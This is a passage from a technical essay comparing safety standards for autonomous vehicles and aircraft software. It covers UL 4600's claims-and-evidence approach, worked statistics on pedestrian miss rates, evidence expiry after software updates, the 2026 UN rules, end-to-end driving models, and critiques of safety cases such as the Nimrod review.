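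The definitions let the developer set the level of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", which the developer writes. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same clause with very different miss rates if each justified its own. The 2023 scope excludes the legal and policy issue of how much risk society should accept, so a regulator or customer would have to supply a number.

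*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey, lists UL 4600's lack of benchmarks and performance criteria as a limitation. The argument for leaving them out was that the industry had not yet settled on a technology or a way of testing it, so any number would have been a guess. That was a good reason not to set numbers in 2020, but without them a passenger cannot tell from conformity alone how safe a vehicle is.

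*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a paper on the robotaxi company's own methods, describes UL 4600 as goal-based, technology-agnostic and non-prescriptive about the overall design process. But the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), does require certain work products, such as a hazard log, though developers can use any reasonable method to find the hazards.

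UL 4600 lets developers use conformity with older standards as evidence in the safety case. It accepts ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the US military standard MIL-STD-882, but requires none of them. A developer can even use different functional safety standards for different subsystems.

Records of compliance with ISO 26262 could support a claim that the detector's computer won't fail without warning, or that the brakes respond to a command, but they provide little evidence about whether the detector recognises a person in a wheelchair. ISO 21448 is more relevant to that question because it requires developers to identify conditions, such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can trigger dangerous behaviour. Developers can then test the detector in those conditions to support the detection claim.

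The consultancy Edge Case Research helped UL develop the standard. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes the template the consultancy uses to sell its experience. The template warns against using the immaturity of machine learning methods as an excuse to skip well-known methods elsewhere in the vehicle.

### One requirement written two ways

In this invented example, a company runs fifty driverless shuttles by day on fixed routes in a town. A committee drafts two alternative clauses to protect pedestrians.

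- **Clause A** names a technique. The software must compare the outline of each object in the camera image with an approved library of pedestrian outlines, and the tests must run every line of the matching code.
- **Clause B** asks for a claim. The developer must show that the shuttle responds in time to pedestrians who are in its path or about to enter it, and must state and justify the highest miss rate that it will accept.

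The company chooses one miss in a million encounters. An encounter is one pedestrian in the shuttle's path or about to enter it, and a miss is an encounter in which the shuttle doesn't brake or steer in time. Clause B doesn't set that number. If the fifty shuttles have 10,000 encounters a day between them, the company accepts an average of one miss every hundred days.

The company's first shuttles use hand-written rules. Clause A suits them, and an inspector needs only the library and a test log. But the shuttles could pass while missing people who carry umbrellas or push prams, because nobody drew those outlines. Under clause B, the company can submit the same library and log, but it must also measure how often the shuttles miss people.

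Next, the company replaces the rules with a detector trained on labelled images. Clause A no longer makes sense, because there is no library of outlines and a single image may run every line of the code. The company must seek an exemption or keep the old software, even if the new detector misses fewer people. Clause B stays the same, as do the claims about manoeuvring and stopping and much of their evidence. The company must gather new evidence about detection, such as miss rates for children and wheelchair users and records of how it collected the training images.

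Finally, the company installs an end-to-end driving model, which has no separate detector. The main claim under clause B still applies, because a person outside the shuttle can see whether it responds in time. The smaller claim that the system detects pedestrians no longer refers to any identifiable part of the software, so the company has to reorganise its argument around tests of the whole vehicle.

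| Software | Clause A | Clause B | Main new evidence under clause B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Applies | Applies | Code review, and tests with people of many shapes and postures |
| Trained detector | Needs an exemption | Applies unchanged | Miss rates on labelled recordings, and records of the training data |
| End-to-end model | Needs an exemption | Main claim applies; the claim about detection needs replacing | Tests of the whole vehicle's response |

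Clause B lasted because the committee wrote it about the shuttle's behaviour. If it had required "the perception component" to detect pedestrians, it would still have looked like a goal, and it would have applied after the change to a trained detector but not after the change to an end-to-end model.

### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose that the shuttle misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, and that encounters are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 - p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect record, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

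(1 - p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 - p) is approximately -p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Encounters without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time for the fleet at 10,000 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 7 hours of a 24-hour average |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 days |
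| 3 million | 1 in a million | 300 days |

The company therefore needs about 3 million encounters without a miss. If there is one miss, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million encounters, and if there are two, it rises to about 6.3 million. A shuttle that only just met the target, with a true rate of one miss per million encounters, would have a 95% chance of at least one miss in 3 million. Even a shuttle with a tenth of that miss rate would have about a one in four chance of at least one miss.

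The encounters also have to be independent of one another. Thirty video frames of the same person crossing the road count as one encounter, and the same few hundred commuters crossing at the same corner every morning provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Distance driven is an even poorer measure, because a shuttle can cover many miles without meeting anyone on foot. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, points out more generally that miles driven are not enough to prove an automated vehicle safe.

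A safety case can use an argument about design to reduce the number of encounters that must be counted. Suppose the company has separate camera and lidar detectors, each misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated. Both would then miss the same person at most once in a million encounters, and 3,000 encounters without a miss by either detector would be enough to support their individual rates.

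The weak point is the assumption that the two sensors' misses are unrelated. If heavy rain hides a pedestrian from both sensors once in 100,000 encounters, the combined rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times what the company claimed. Ruling out shared causes by counting alone would again take 3 million encounters, so the company needs physical reasons to expect unrelated misses, and targeted tests in rain. A company can't make this argument for an end-to-end model that reads both sensors through one network, unless it adds a separate emergency braking system.

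### When evidence expires

The 3 million encounters are evidence about only one version of the software. If the company retrains its detector, it still has to show the claim of one miss in a million, but the old record no longer supports it. This is evidence expiry, the point at which evidence stops supporting a claim because the system, its use or the test has changed.

Each kind of change can happen to the shuttles. Retraining changes the system. Running the service after dark changes its use, and so does a sudden rise in electric scooter use, even if the company does nothing. The test changes if engineers add the recordings that the detector failed on to the training data and run the same test again. The new detector may pass because it has already seen those pedestrians, so the result is little evidence of how it will handle others.

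Clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks that software updates create. Wagner and Carlan go further and recommend reviewing and republishing the safety case after every safety-relevant change, because an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. They also want each claim linked to its evidence, so that a tool can identify what a change affects. If the system gets a new detector, for example, the tool should flag the miss rates but not the brake tests.

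Retesting may not keep up with the updates. If the company updates its software every month, each version meets about 300,000 pedestrians before the next one replaces it. Even if it misses none, that record supports a bound of only one in 100,000, ten times weaker than the claim. The company could combine the records of successive versions, but it would have to argue that no update made the shuttle worse, and a clean record for the older versions doesn't show that.

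A trained detector is easier to retest. The company can replay its recorded encounters through the new version and count the misses without sending a shuttle onto the road. Hoss and colleagues call this open-loop testing. It works because the detector only identifies what is there and does not affect what happens next. The recordings also become outdated, for example when the company fits a different camera.

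The company can't test an end-to-end model on the recordings in the same way. If the model brakes earlier than the old software did, the recording soon stops matching what the shuttle would have seen. The company has to test on the road or in a simulator that responds to the model's actions. If it uses a simulator, it also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate, which is hard to get because sensors interact with the real world in ways that are difficult to simulate.

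Clause A takes far less work to satisfy again after a change to the matching code, since an engineer reruns the coverage tool and files the log. Clause B's wording stays usable for longer, but a change that took the company's engineers a week can require months of new testing.

### Watching the claim in service

Because some evidence will always be out of date or incomplete, UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking their claims after release. They do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why. A measurement such as ride smoothness, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes, is not an SPI unless it has a threshold and is attached to a claim.

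Evidence and indicators can use the same kinds of data, but developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, while an indicator is meant to reveal that the claim is wrong. Wagner and Carlan point out that all the indicators should be satisfied when a vehicle enters service, but that confidence in them is low then because there is so little data.

A lagging indicator counts things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions or, for the shuttles, pedestrians missed. Suppose the company reviews its recordings and finds one miss in the first 500,000 encounters. This doesn't refute the claim, because a shuttle with a miss rate of exactly one in a million would have at least one miss in that many encounters 39% of the time. It would have two or more 9% of the time, and three or more only 1.4% of the time.

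Three misses would be a reasonable threshold. If the true rate were ten times worse than claimed, the indicator would have an 88% chance of reaching that threshold within the 500,000 encounters. But the shuttles would take fifty days to have that many encounters, and would miss five people on average in that time. A company that updates its software monthly would by then have replaced the version that missed them.

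For this reason a developer also needs leading indicators, which detect problems before anyone gets hurt. A note in the standard rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The shuttle company could count the pedestrians whom the lidar detects but the camera misses. Its safety case assumes that the camera misses at most one in 1,000, or ten on an average day. If the count reached 25 in one day, the company would know by the evening that the assumption was almost certainly wrong. The count would not include pedestrians whom both sensors missed.

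That blind spot is an example of a general weakness. Ratiu and colleagues, from Volkswagen group companies and German universities, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, that a safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and that a warning may come too late for the developer to respond. They suggest a second layer of monitoring, which would raise an alarm if, for example, a crash occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Their analysis lists ways the approach could fail but has no fleet data on how often it does. They note that the approach's limitations are not well studied.

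When an indicator fires, the developer can slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet while it corrects the software or the safety case. The indicators may also need replacing. If the shuttle company moves to an end-to-end model, it will no longer have a separate camera detector to compare with the lidar, so the daily count no longer measures anything. Prompt 14.6.2.2 requires developers to consider updating their indicators whenever they analyse the safety impact of a software update.

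## Whether UL 4600 stays valid as driving software changes

Like clause B in the shuttle example, parts of UL 4600 are about what the vehicle does. But the standard also has separate clauses for the jobs inside a driving system: perception, prediction (working out where other road users will go next), planning (choosing a path), and trajectory control (steering and braking to follow that path). Since the first edition came out in April 2020, some developers have replaced the separate components for these jobs with one end-to-end model, so the three tests of survival can be applied to the standard's own record.

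### Why its supporters expect it to last

When UL launched the standard, Koopman said that the safety-case approach would help ensure safety without overly constraining a quickly evolving technology. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, he argues that 2020 was not too early for a standard and that UL 4600 would not lock in outdated technology, because it only sets criteria for judging the safety case and leaves the technology and the design approach open.

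UL 4600 doesn't require developers to fit lidar or to drive a fixed number of test miles before release, according to *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023) by UL Solutions, a testing company that sells training and assessments for the standard. Developers must instead argue that their own mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is enough, both for the first version of the vehicle and for each software update.

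A developer who swaps lidar for cameras, or one kind of neural network for another, needs no exemption from UL 4600. This is an advantage over Part 6 of ISO 26262. By Salay and colleagues' count, about 40% of that part's unit-level techniques don't apply to neural networks.

However, UL Solutions also writes that the safety case must argue the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects with whatever sensors it has. That wording allows for any sensors but assumes the software divides its surroundings into objects. An end-to-end model might steer around a fallen branch without labelling it as a branch, or as an object at all.

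### Why UL changed the text

UL published a second edition in March 2022 and a third in March 2023. If new driving methods had been making the wording obsolete, the revisions should reflect that. UL lists seven changes in the second edition, and UL Solutions lists four in the third. The table sorts these changes by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Second edition (2022) | Third edition (2023) |
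|---|---|---|
| New vehicle types | None | Safety case framework revised for trucks; examples about trucks |
| Clearer terms | "Self-audit" renamed "self-assessment" | More precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator |
| Protecting people when something goes wrong | Occupants or authorised operators can get out safely on demand | Requirements for the vehicle's behaviour after an incident |
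| General revision of the assurance method | Changes on the safety case, on hazards and on assessment | None |
| Perception | Changes on sensors and on object tracking | None |

The lists give topics but not reasons, so this sorting is partly inference. The clauses on getting out of the vehicle and on behaviour after an incident look like lessons from past incidents, but neither list includes one, and the panel may have anticipated these problems.

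Trucking provides the clearest evidence that UL 4600 can cover new cases. UL had set up a separate panel to write a trucking standard, UL 4600-2. According to *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, a notice from UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that now publishes the standard, the panel members decided that automated trucks and cars weren't different enough to need separate standards, and the two panels merged. But automated trucks are a new use for existing driving methods, so they test whether the standard applies to different vehicles more than whether it stays valid when the methods change.

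None of the eleven changes was clearly a response to a new method, and only the two perception changes could plausibly have been. Developers did change how they do object tracking, which means following the same object from one moment to the next, but the panel might equally have been correcting weak wording. The headings still refer to sensors and tracked objects, which suggests that the panel wasn't adapting the text to software without a separate tracker.

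This is encouraging but not strong evidence. If no new method forced any of the changes, the text has gone six and a half years without an invalidating change. By the formula used earlier for process rules, the chance of a clean record that long is exp(-6.5 × L), where L is the yearly rate of such changes. The chance would be 72% for a text invalidated once every twenty years on average, and 20% for one invalidated once every four years. The record is therefore less than four times as likely for the more durable text. At the 95% level, it is also consistent with a rate as high as one invalidating change every 2.2 years.

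The standard may also go unrevised because the committee hasn't caught up. Koopman expected an update every year or two, so that the standard would evolve with the industry. In June 2026 the third edition was still UL's current one, more than three years after it came out. Frequent updates also create work for developers, who must revise their safety cases. UL 4600 therefore allows a reasonable transition period in which a developer can use an older edition and still claim conformance.

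### When one model does every job

An end-to-end model is a harder test of UL 4600 than a truck is, because it removes components that several clauses cover. The number of clauses left with nothing to apply to depends on the model's output. Some models output a planned path, which ordinary software then follows, while others output steering and braking commands directly.

| Subject of the clauses | What remains of it in an end-to-end system | What the developer can still show |
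|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras and other sensors are still separate hardware | Much the same evidence as before |
| Perception | No list of objects, unless the developer trains the model to report one | Whether the vehicle responds to what is there |
| Prediction | No separate forecast of what others will do | Responses when, for example, a cyclist suddenly changes course |
| Planning | A path to inspect, if the model outputs one | Whether the path is safe, or how the whole vehicle behaves |
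| Trajectory control | A separate controller, if the model outputs a path | Accuracy in following the path, or how the whole vehicle behaves |

UL 4600 mandates no technology, but it can still favour one design. A developer whose model outputs a path keeps most of the planning and control evidence, while one whose model outputs commands has to rebuild that part of the safety case, even if its vehicle drives equally well.

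Perception is the most difficult case because clause 8.4.1 calls for at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate. On a strict reading, a developer whose model never lists objects can't supply either rate, and so can't conform. The standard would then block a method, much as a process rule does. On a looser reading, the developer can redefine both errors in terms of behaviour, counting a failure to respond to a pedestrian as a false negative and unnecessary braking as a false positive.

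The looser reading keeps the clause usable but changes what engineers measure. Suppose a test route has 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom are about to step into the vehicle's path. An engineer can check a separate detector against all 1,000, and a perfect record gives a 95% upper bound on its miss rate of about 0.3%. An engineer who can see only the vehicle's response gets clear evidence from only the 50, because the correct response to a person waiting on the pavement is often to keep driving. A perfect record on those 50 gives an upper bound of about 6%. To reach the 0.3% bound, the developer needs twenty times as many pedestrians, unless it stages the encounters on a track or in a simulator.

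A developer might avoid this by training the model to report objects as a side output. But the model could report a pedestrian and fail to brake, or brake for someone it never reported. A miss rate for the side output supports a claim about driving only if the developer also shows that the driving depends on those reports. The developer could check this by removing a pedestrian from a recorded scene and seeing whether the report and the planned path both change.

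The strict reading is defensible because a developer who cannot say how often its vehicle fails to notice people has a gap in its safety case, whatever the architecture, and the clause exposes it. On this view, the extra work arises because the model is hard to examine. The defence is weaker if a developer has good evidence about the vehicle's behaviour and must produce object-level numbers only to satisfy the wording.

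The clauses that don't depend on the architecture still apply in full. The developer of an end-to-end system has to define where the vehicle may drive, keep a hazard log, control the risks of each update and monitor whether its safety claims hold in service. But monitoring is harder because the developer may have no intermediate output to examine when an indicator crosses its threshold.

Published examples give these developers limited help. In January 2025 BSI, Britain's national standards body, released *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components*, a worked example that applies the car industry's AI specification to an object-detection function. The shuttle company could have used it after moving to a trained detector, but much less of it would carry over to an end-to-end model.

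UL 4600 therefore gets a different result on each of the three tests. The text is still in force. The requirement for a safety case still applies to an end-to-end system, but several clauses about separate driving functions apply only if an assessor accepts a reinterpretation of them. It is unknown whether conformity still distinguishes safe vehicles from unsafe ones, because finding out would require comparing the crash records of conforming and nonconforming vehicles.

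### A standard that its drafters expected to revise

UL 4600's drafters expected it to need updating. In 2019, while it was still a draft, Koopman and three co-authors argued that both the standard and the safety case would have to evolve with the technology and with accumulated experience, and they wanted feedback paths for both. They also considered external assessment necessary, partly for transparency and partly to make sure that somebody recorded the lessons.

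On this view, a perception clause that fits end-to-end models badly should be revised, but it doesn't refute the approach. This fairly answers critics who expect the text to last unchanged. It also means that how well the standard lasts depends on whether the panel learns of such problems in time.

The published standard is weaker on this point than the 2019 proposal. The developer can use its own employee as the independent assessor and needn't show its safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report states how far the developer conforms but doesn't include the contents of the safety case. A company could find that a clause makes no sense for its model, agree with its assessor to reinterpret it, and never tell the panel.

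The panel can also learn from its voting members, who come from developers, suppliers, consumer groups, assessment organisations, universities and government. Anyone else can ask to take part in revisions without a vote. UL can issue changes when they are needed instead of waiting for a fixed revision date, so quick corrections are possible, but they depend on volunteers reporting the problem.

### What the UN regulation fixes

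Governments have now written rules that take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), countries adopted identical requirements in two votes, under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, which allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

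The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expects them to enter into force in January 2027. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, gives the date as late July 2026 in *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but the secretary is closer to the process.

ERTICO also reports that the forum updated ninety existing vehicle regulations to make them compatible with automated driving. Many of the updates may be small, but their number supports the view that detailed rules contain assumptions their writers never noticed, such as that a person is driving.

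The new rules combine a safety case with three other duties, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft. The manufacturer must run a safety management system covering the whole life of the product, with internal and external audits. It must test on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, and show that its simulators are credible. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027, also combines safety-management duties with simulation, field and road tests, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

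The differences from UL 4600 lie mainly in who checks the work and what happens afterwards.

| | UL 4600 | UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Binding once a country applies them |
| Level of safety | Acceptable risk, as the safety case defines it | No unreasonable risk, without a numerical limit |
| Outside check | Independent assessor, who may be an employee | External audits, and review by authorities, who may ask for more tests |
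| Testing | The developer justifies its own mix | Track, road and simulation |
| After release | Indicators attached to claims | Monitoring, with reports to authorities |

External audits and reports to authorities are close to the feedback that UL 4600's drafters asked for in 2019. Authorities can notice when several manufacturers report the same kind of failure, even if no manufacturer raises it with a committee.

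The UN rules also state some requirements for the driving itself. Sidley quotes one from the draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. A regulator can apply this to hand-written rules, a trained detector or an end-to-end model, because it describes the vehicle's external behaviour. But no developer can prove in advance that a fleet will never cause a collision, so before release the requirement does little to distinguish a good system from a slightly worse one, and the safety case has to make that distinction.

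GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a package of amendments from May 2026 that includes some exact figures. A table about falling back to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder, gives a deceleration of 4 m/s², which stops a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h in about 24 metres. The package also requires recording images for seven seconds before and seven seconds after an event. The working party adopted a revised version of the package that month. Neither the deceleration nor the recording time depends on how the software drives, so a new kind of model is unlikely to make them obsolete.

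### What it leaves open

The rules set no numerical limit on how often an automated vehicle may crash. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the required level of safety would mean at least that of a competent and careful human driver. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that comparison, so two manufacturers could still choose different benchmarks.

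This flexibility limits where governments can use the text. US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN rules into its regulations. The US road safety agency is instead preparing voluntary guidance and has suggested a chapter on safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027.

Officials have already started on a second phase of the rules, and much of the early work concerns defects unrelated to new technology. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. A working group had also dealt with nearly 60 requests to change the guidance before the forum adopted it.

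End-to-end driving, by contrast, is on the agenda because a method changed. Japan presented a plan for it in October 2026. According to its paper, end-to-end systems respond more flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which lowers the cost of deployment. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. It wants officials to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to these systems, and then consider amendments.

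A requirement specific to end-to-end models would be hard to reconcile with the draft mandate for the second phase, which calls for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals. Officials could avoid the conflict by specifying a result instead. For example, they might require every manufacturer to be able to reconstruct why a vehicle acted as it did before a crash. That requirement would apply to any software, although it would be much harder to meet with an end-to-end model. Compliance with a rule requiring a separate object detector would be easier to check, but the rule could become obsolete as soon as developers found a better way to explain a model's decisions. The mandate sets January 2029 as the deadline for draft proposals, so a binding rule may be years away.

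Part of the monitoring problem may be easier because regulators can measure some warning signs from outside the software. The European Commission reported in October 2026 on indicators such as distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. Using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it found that distance headway separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This means the indicator would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Headway would still be a meaningful measurement after the driving software was replaced, unlike a comparison between a camera detector and a lidar detector. But the data came from human drivers, and an automated vehicle may get into trouble in situations where its headway looks normal.

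The Netherlands has proposed a different answer to frequent retraining, an "AI management system" presented in October 2026 that would regulate the manufacturer's procedures for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Regulators would not need a separate test procedure for each AI product or have to approve the vehicle again after each model update. This could keep up with monthly releases, which repeated approval probably could not. However, a manufacturer can follow a sound procedure and still release a worse model, and the authorities might learn of it only from reports of what happened on the road.

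## What an auditor can check under each kind of standard

UL 4600 and the new UN rules leave it to the developer to argue that its vehicle is safe, so they work only if someone else can check the argument. A reviewer can check conformity (whether the developer did what the standard requires) and judge adequacy (whether the work gives good reason to think the product is safe). Under a process standard, the reviewer mostly checks conformity, while under a claims-and-evidence standard, somebody also has to judge adequacy for each product.

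### Reviewing a DO-178C submission

Suppose a company has written the software that controls an airliner's wheel brakes, and a failure could be catastrophic. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at that level, according to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). The company first gives the aviation authority a plan for meeting them. At the end it submits a summary of its work and an index identifying the exact version of the software. It keeps the requirements, review records and test results ready for inspection.

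The reviewer can go through the objectives one at a time and look for the records for each. Gaps include a requirement without a test, a test without a result, and a line of code that no test exercised and nobody explained. Two competent reviewers should agree about such gaps because the standard specifies what to look for.

Auditors still have to use judgement under a prescriptive standard. A signed checklist shows that somebody reviewed the requirements for accuracy, but not that they did it well. An alternative method is also hard to judge, because the committee that wrote the standard didn't always record what the usual method was for. Rushby's example is the part of DO-178C on checking the software's high-level requirements against the needs of the aircraft system. Two of its objectives do this directly, since together they establish that the software requirements leave nothing out and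 add nothing extra. Rushby had to work out the purpose of the other five himself. One calls for requirements that engineers can verify, which he reads as a way to increase confidence in the other checks.

A submission can also be in perfect order and still describe a dangerous product. Suppose the system requirements tell the software to allow braking only when the wheels are spinning, and nobody considered that they might not spin on a flooded runway. The company could then implement and test the wrong behaviour without breaking any rule. In 2015 Rushby wrote that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software. Investigators had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, but DO-178C does not cover those requirements. The record for software is very good, although Rushby points out that it is less relevant to new kinds of system and new ways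 of checking them.

### Reviewing a safety case for the same brakes

If the company submits a safety case instead, the reviewer starts from the claim that the braking software is acceptably safe and follows it down through smaller claims to the evidence. Much of the evidence could be the same test results and review records, but the safety case adds the company's reasons for thinking the evidence is enough.

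A reviewer can easily spot a claim with no evidence under it, but a missing claim is harder to notice. Rushby's example is an argument that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, which works only if there are no other modes. Someone reviewing the brakes would have to think to ask whether "on the ground" includes being towed with the engines off. UL 4600's prompts help reviewers catch this kind of omission, but many safety cases have no such list to check against.

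The reviewer must then decide how strong the whole argument is. Each step gives a good reason to accept a claim without proving it, and Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess such arguments. Suppose a safety case needs all ten of its steps to be sound, and two reviewers agree that each step has a 95% chance of being sound. If flaws in the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If flaws always occur together, it is 95%, and if they never do, it is 50%. The reviewers could therefore agree about every step but disagree about whether to approve the brakes, because they make different assumptions about how the flaws are related.

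| | DO-178C submission | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer has | A plan, a summary and records for each objective | Claims, an argument and evidence |
| What counts as missing | An objective without its records | A claim without evidence, or a hazard that no claim covers |
| What needs judgement | The quality of the recorded work, and any alternative method | Whether the evidence is enough, at each step and overall |
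| What can be wrong when the file looks complete | The system requirements, or the committee's view of what work is adequate | An argument that persuaded the reviewer but is unsound |

### One brake system assured both ways

Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid made a similar comparison in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013). They applied both approaches to an aircraft wheel-brake system and compared them on clarity, rationale, ease of review, predictability and effort.

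Compliance with the prescriptive standard was easier to check, and the process was more predictable. The explicit argument in the goal-based approach made it easier to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The researchers could not establish which approach cost more.

These findings are qualitative and concern one system. All four researchers work on safety cases, so their finding that prescription is easier to check and more predictable deserves somewhat more trust than their finding in favour of explicit arguments. Two of them, Habli and Hawkins, later co-wrote *Safety Cases*, which questioned the evidence for the method.

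The advantage of prescriptive standards probably depends largely on stable technology. A reviewer can check compliance quickly because a committee has already decided which work suffices for a given kind of software. When a company replaces its code with a trained component, that decision no longer covers the product. Under ISO 26262, for example, the company would have to give a rationale for each technique it used in place of those the standard lists, and the reviewer would have to judge whether those reasons were good enough. This is much like reviewing a safety case, except that the reasons are scattered across the file.

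### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved RAF Nimrod XV230, which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so drawing up the safety case became essentially a "tick-box" exercise. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the review called the result "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

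Haddon-Cave found that a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's safety cases, like the Nimrod's, were long and obscure and failed to concentrate on the major hazards. The ministry routinely outsourced them to consultants who knew little about operating or maintaining the aircraft and in some cases might never have seen one. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) also listed process-only audits as a shortcoming. An auditor who checked only that the Nimrod safety case existed, had the right sections and had gone through the right steps would have found nothing wrong.

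Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of the method. Early researchers wanted engineers to write the argument alongside the design, so that finding a weak point would lead to a change in the product. The Nimrod safety case was written to justify an old aircraft that everyone already trusted. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", presumably so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance.

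Prescriptive rules also produce paperwork. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a consultant at the security firm, makes the familiar point that prescribed steps encourage box-ticking. This shows only that both approaches can fail in the same way. A safety case produced as a box-ticking exercise may even do more harm than a checklist completed that way, because the safety case concludes that the aircraft is safe, while the checklist records only that somebody completed the steps.

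Critics also doubt the motives behind goal-based rules. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote that pressure from the companies seeking certification had often driven government interest in performance-based regulation. Wilkinson replied on the US Chemical Safety Board's website that complying with safety case requirements "was not a cheap and easy exercise" and gave companies much more responsibility. Both may be right, since a company might prefer a more expensive duty if it has more control over it.

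Neither side has much data. In a study of safety cases in healthcare, Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulatory oversight. Habli and colleagues report that the main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, so it mostly records what practitioners believe. They add that better research is hard to do because few safety cases are public.

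### The objection that reviewers miss bad arguments

A reviewer who reads every page of a safety case may still accept faulty reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), looked for such faults in three published safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, another was a preliminary study for managing all of that airspace as one system, and the third concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then met to agree on a final list.

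The overlap column below is the sum of the two reviewers' counts minus the number of distinct faults.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after both agreed that one was sound |

The reviewers agreed even less about the vertical-distance case than this small overlap suggests. Fifteen of its 29 faults were repetitions of one bad inference. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked only the first few. If that inference counts once, the reviewers found 15 different faults between them, including only one that both noticed. Each also marked two instances of ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two.

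The most common fault in that case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Four statements were offered as support, but three of them said only that various parts of the training had been specified. An auditor checking for completeness would see four supporting statements and miss this fault.

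The reviewers did better on the whole-airspace study. Both noticed that its safety argument for the whole airspace was based on the safety of each region and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

These results are weaker evidence about safety than they might seem, because Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and not the systems themselves. A safe system can have a badly argued safety case. They limited two of the reviews to the diagrams, nine pages in one case and two in the other. Both of those safety cases were preliminary, and neither reviewer was an expert in the subject. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure agreement, and the two agreed on a common list after comparing notes. This suggests that reviewers differ more in which faults they notice than in what they count as a fault,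 which is a good reason to appoint two.

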